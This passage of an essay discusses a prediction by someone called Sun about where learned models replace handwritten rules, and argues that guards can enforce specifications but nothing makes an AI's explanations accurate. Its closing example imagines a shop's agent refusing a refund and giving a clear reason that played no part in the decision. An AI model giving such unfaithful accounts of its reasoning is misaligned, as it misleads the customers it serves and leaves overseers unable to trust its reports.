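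Sun's prediction therefore fits some kinds of work much better than others. In conversation and perception, learned models have largely replaced handwritten rules, and logic remains mainly in the requirements and checks around those models. In mathematics and software, AI systems use proof checkers constantly while they work, and people may read only the final statement.

Sun also suggests that explanations and specifications need not match what happens inside the AI, provided that people can understand them and use them to predict its behaviour. This is right for a specification that a guard enforces, because the guard makes the agent's actions follow the rule. No such mechanism makes an explanation accurate. If the shop's agent refuses a refund and gives a clear reason that played no part in the decision, the customer may correct the supposed problem, apply again and be refused again.
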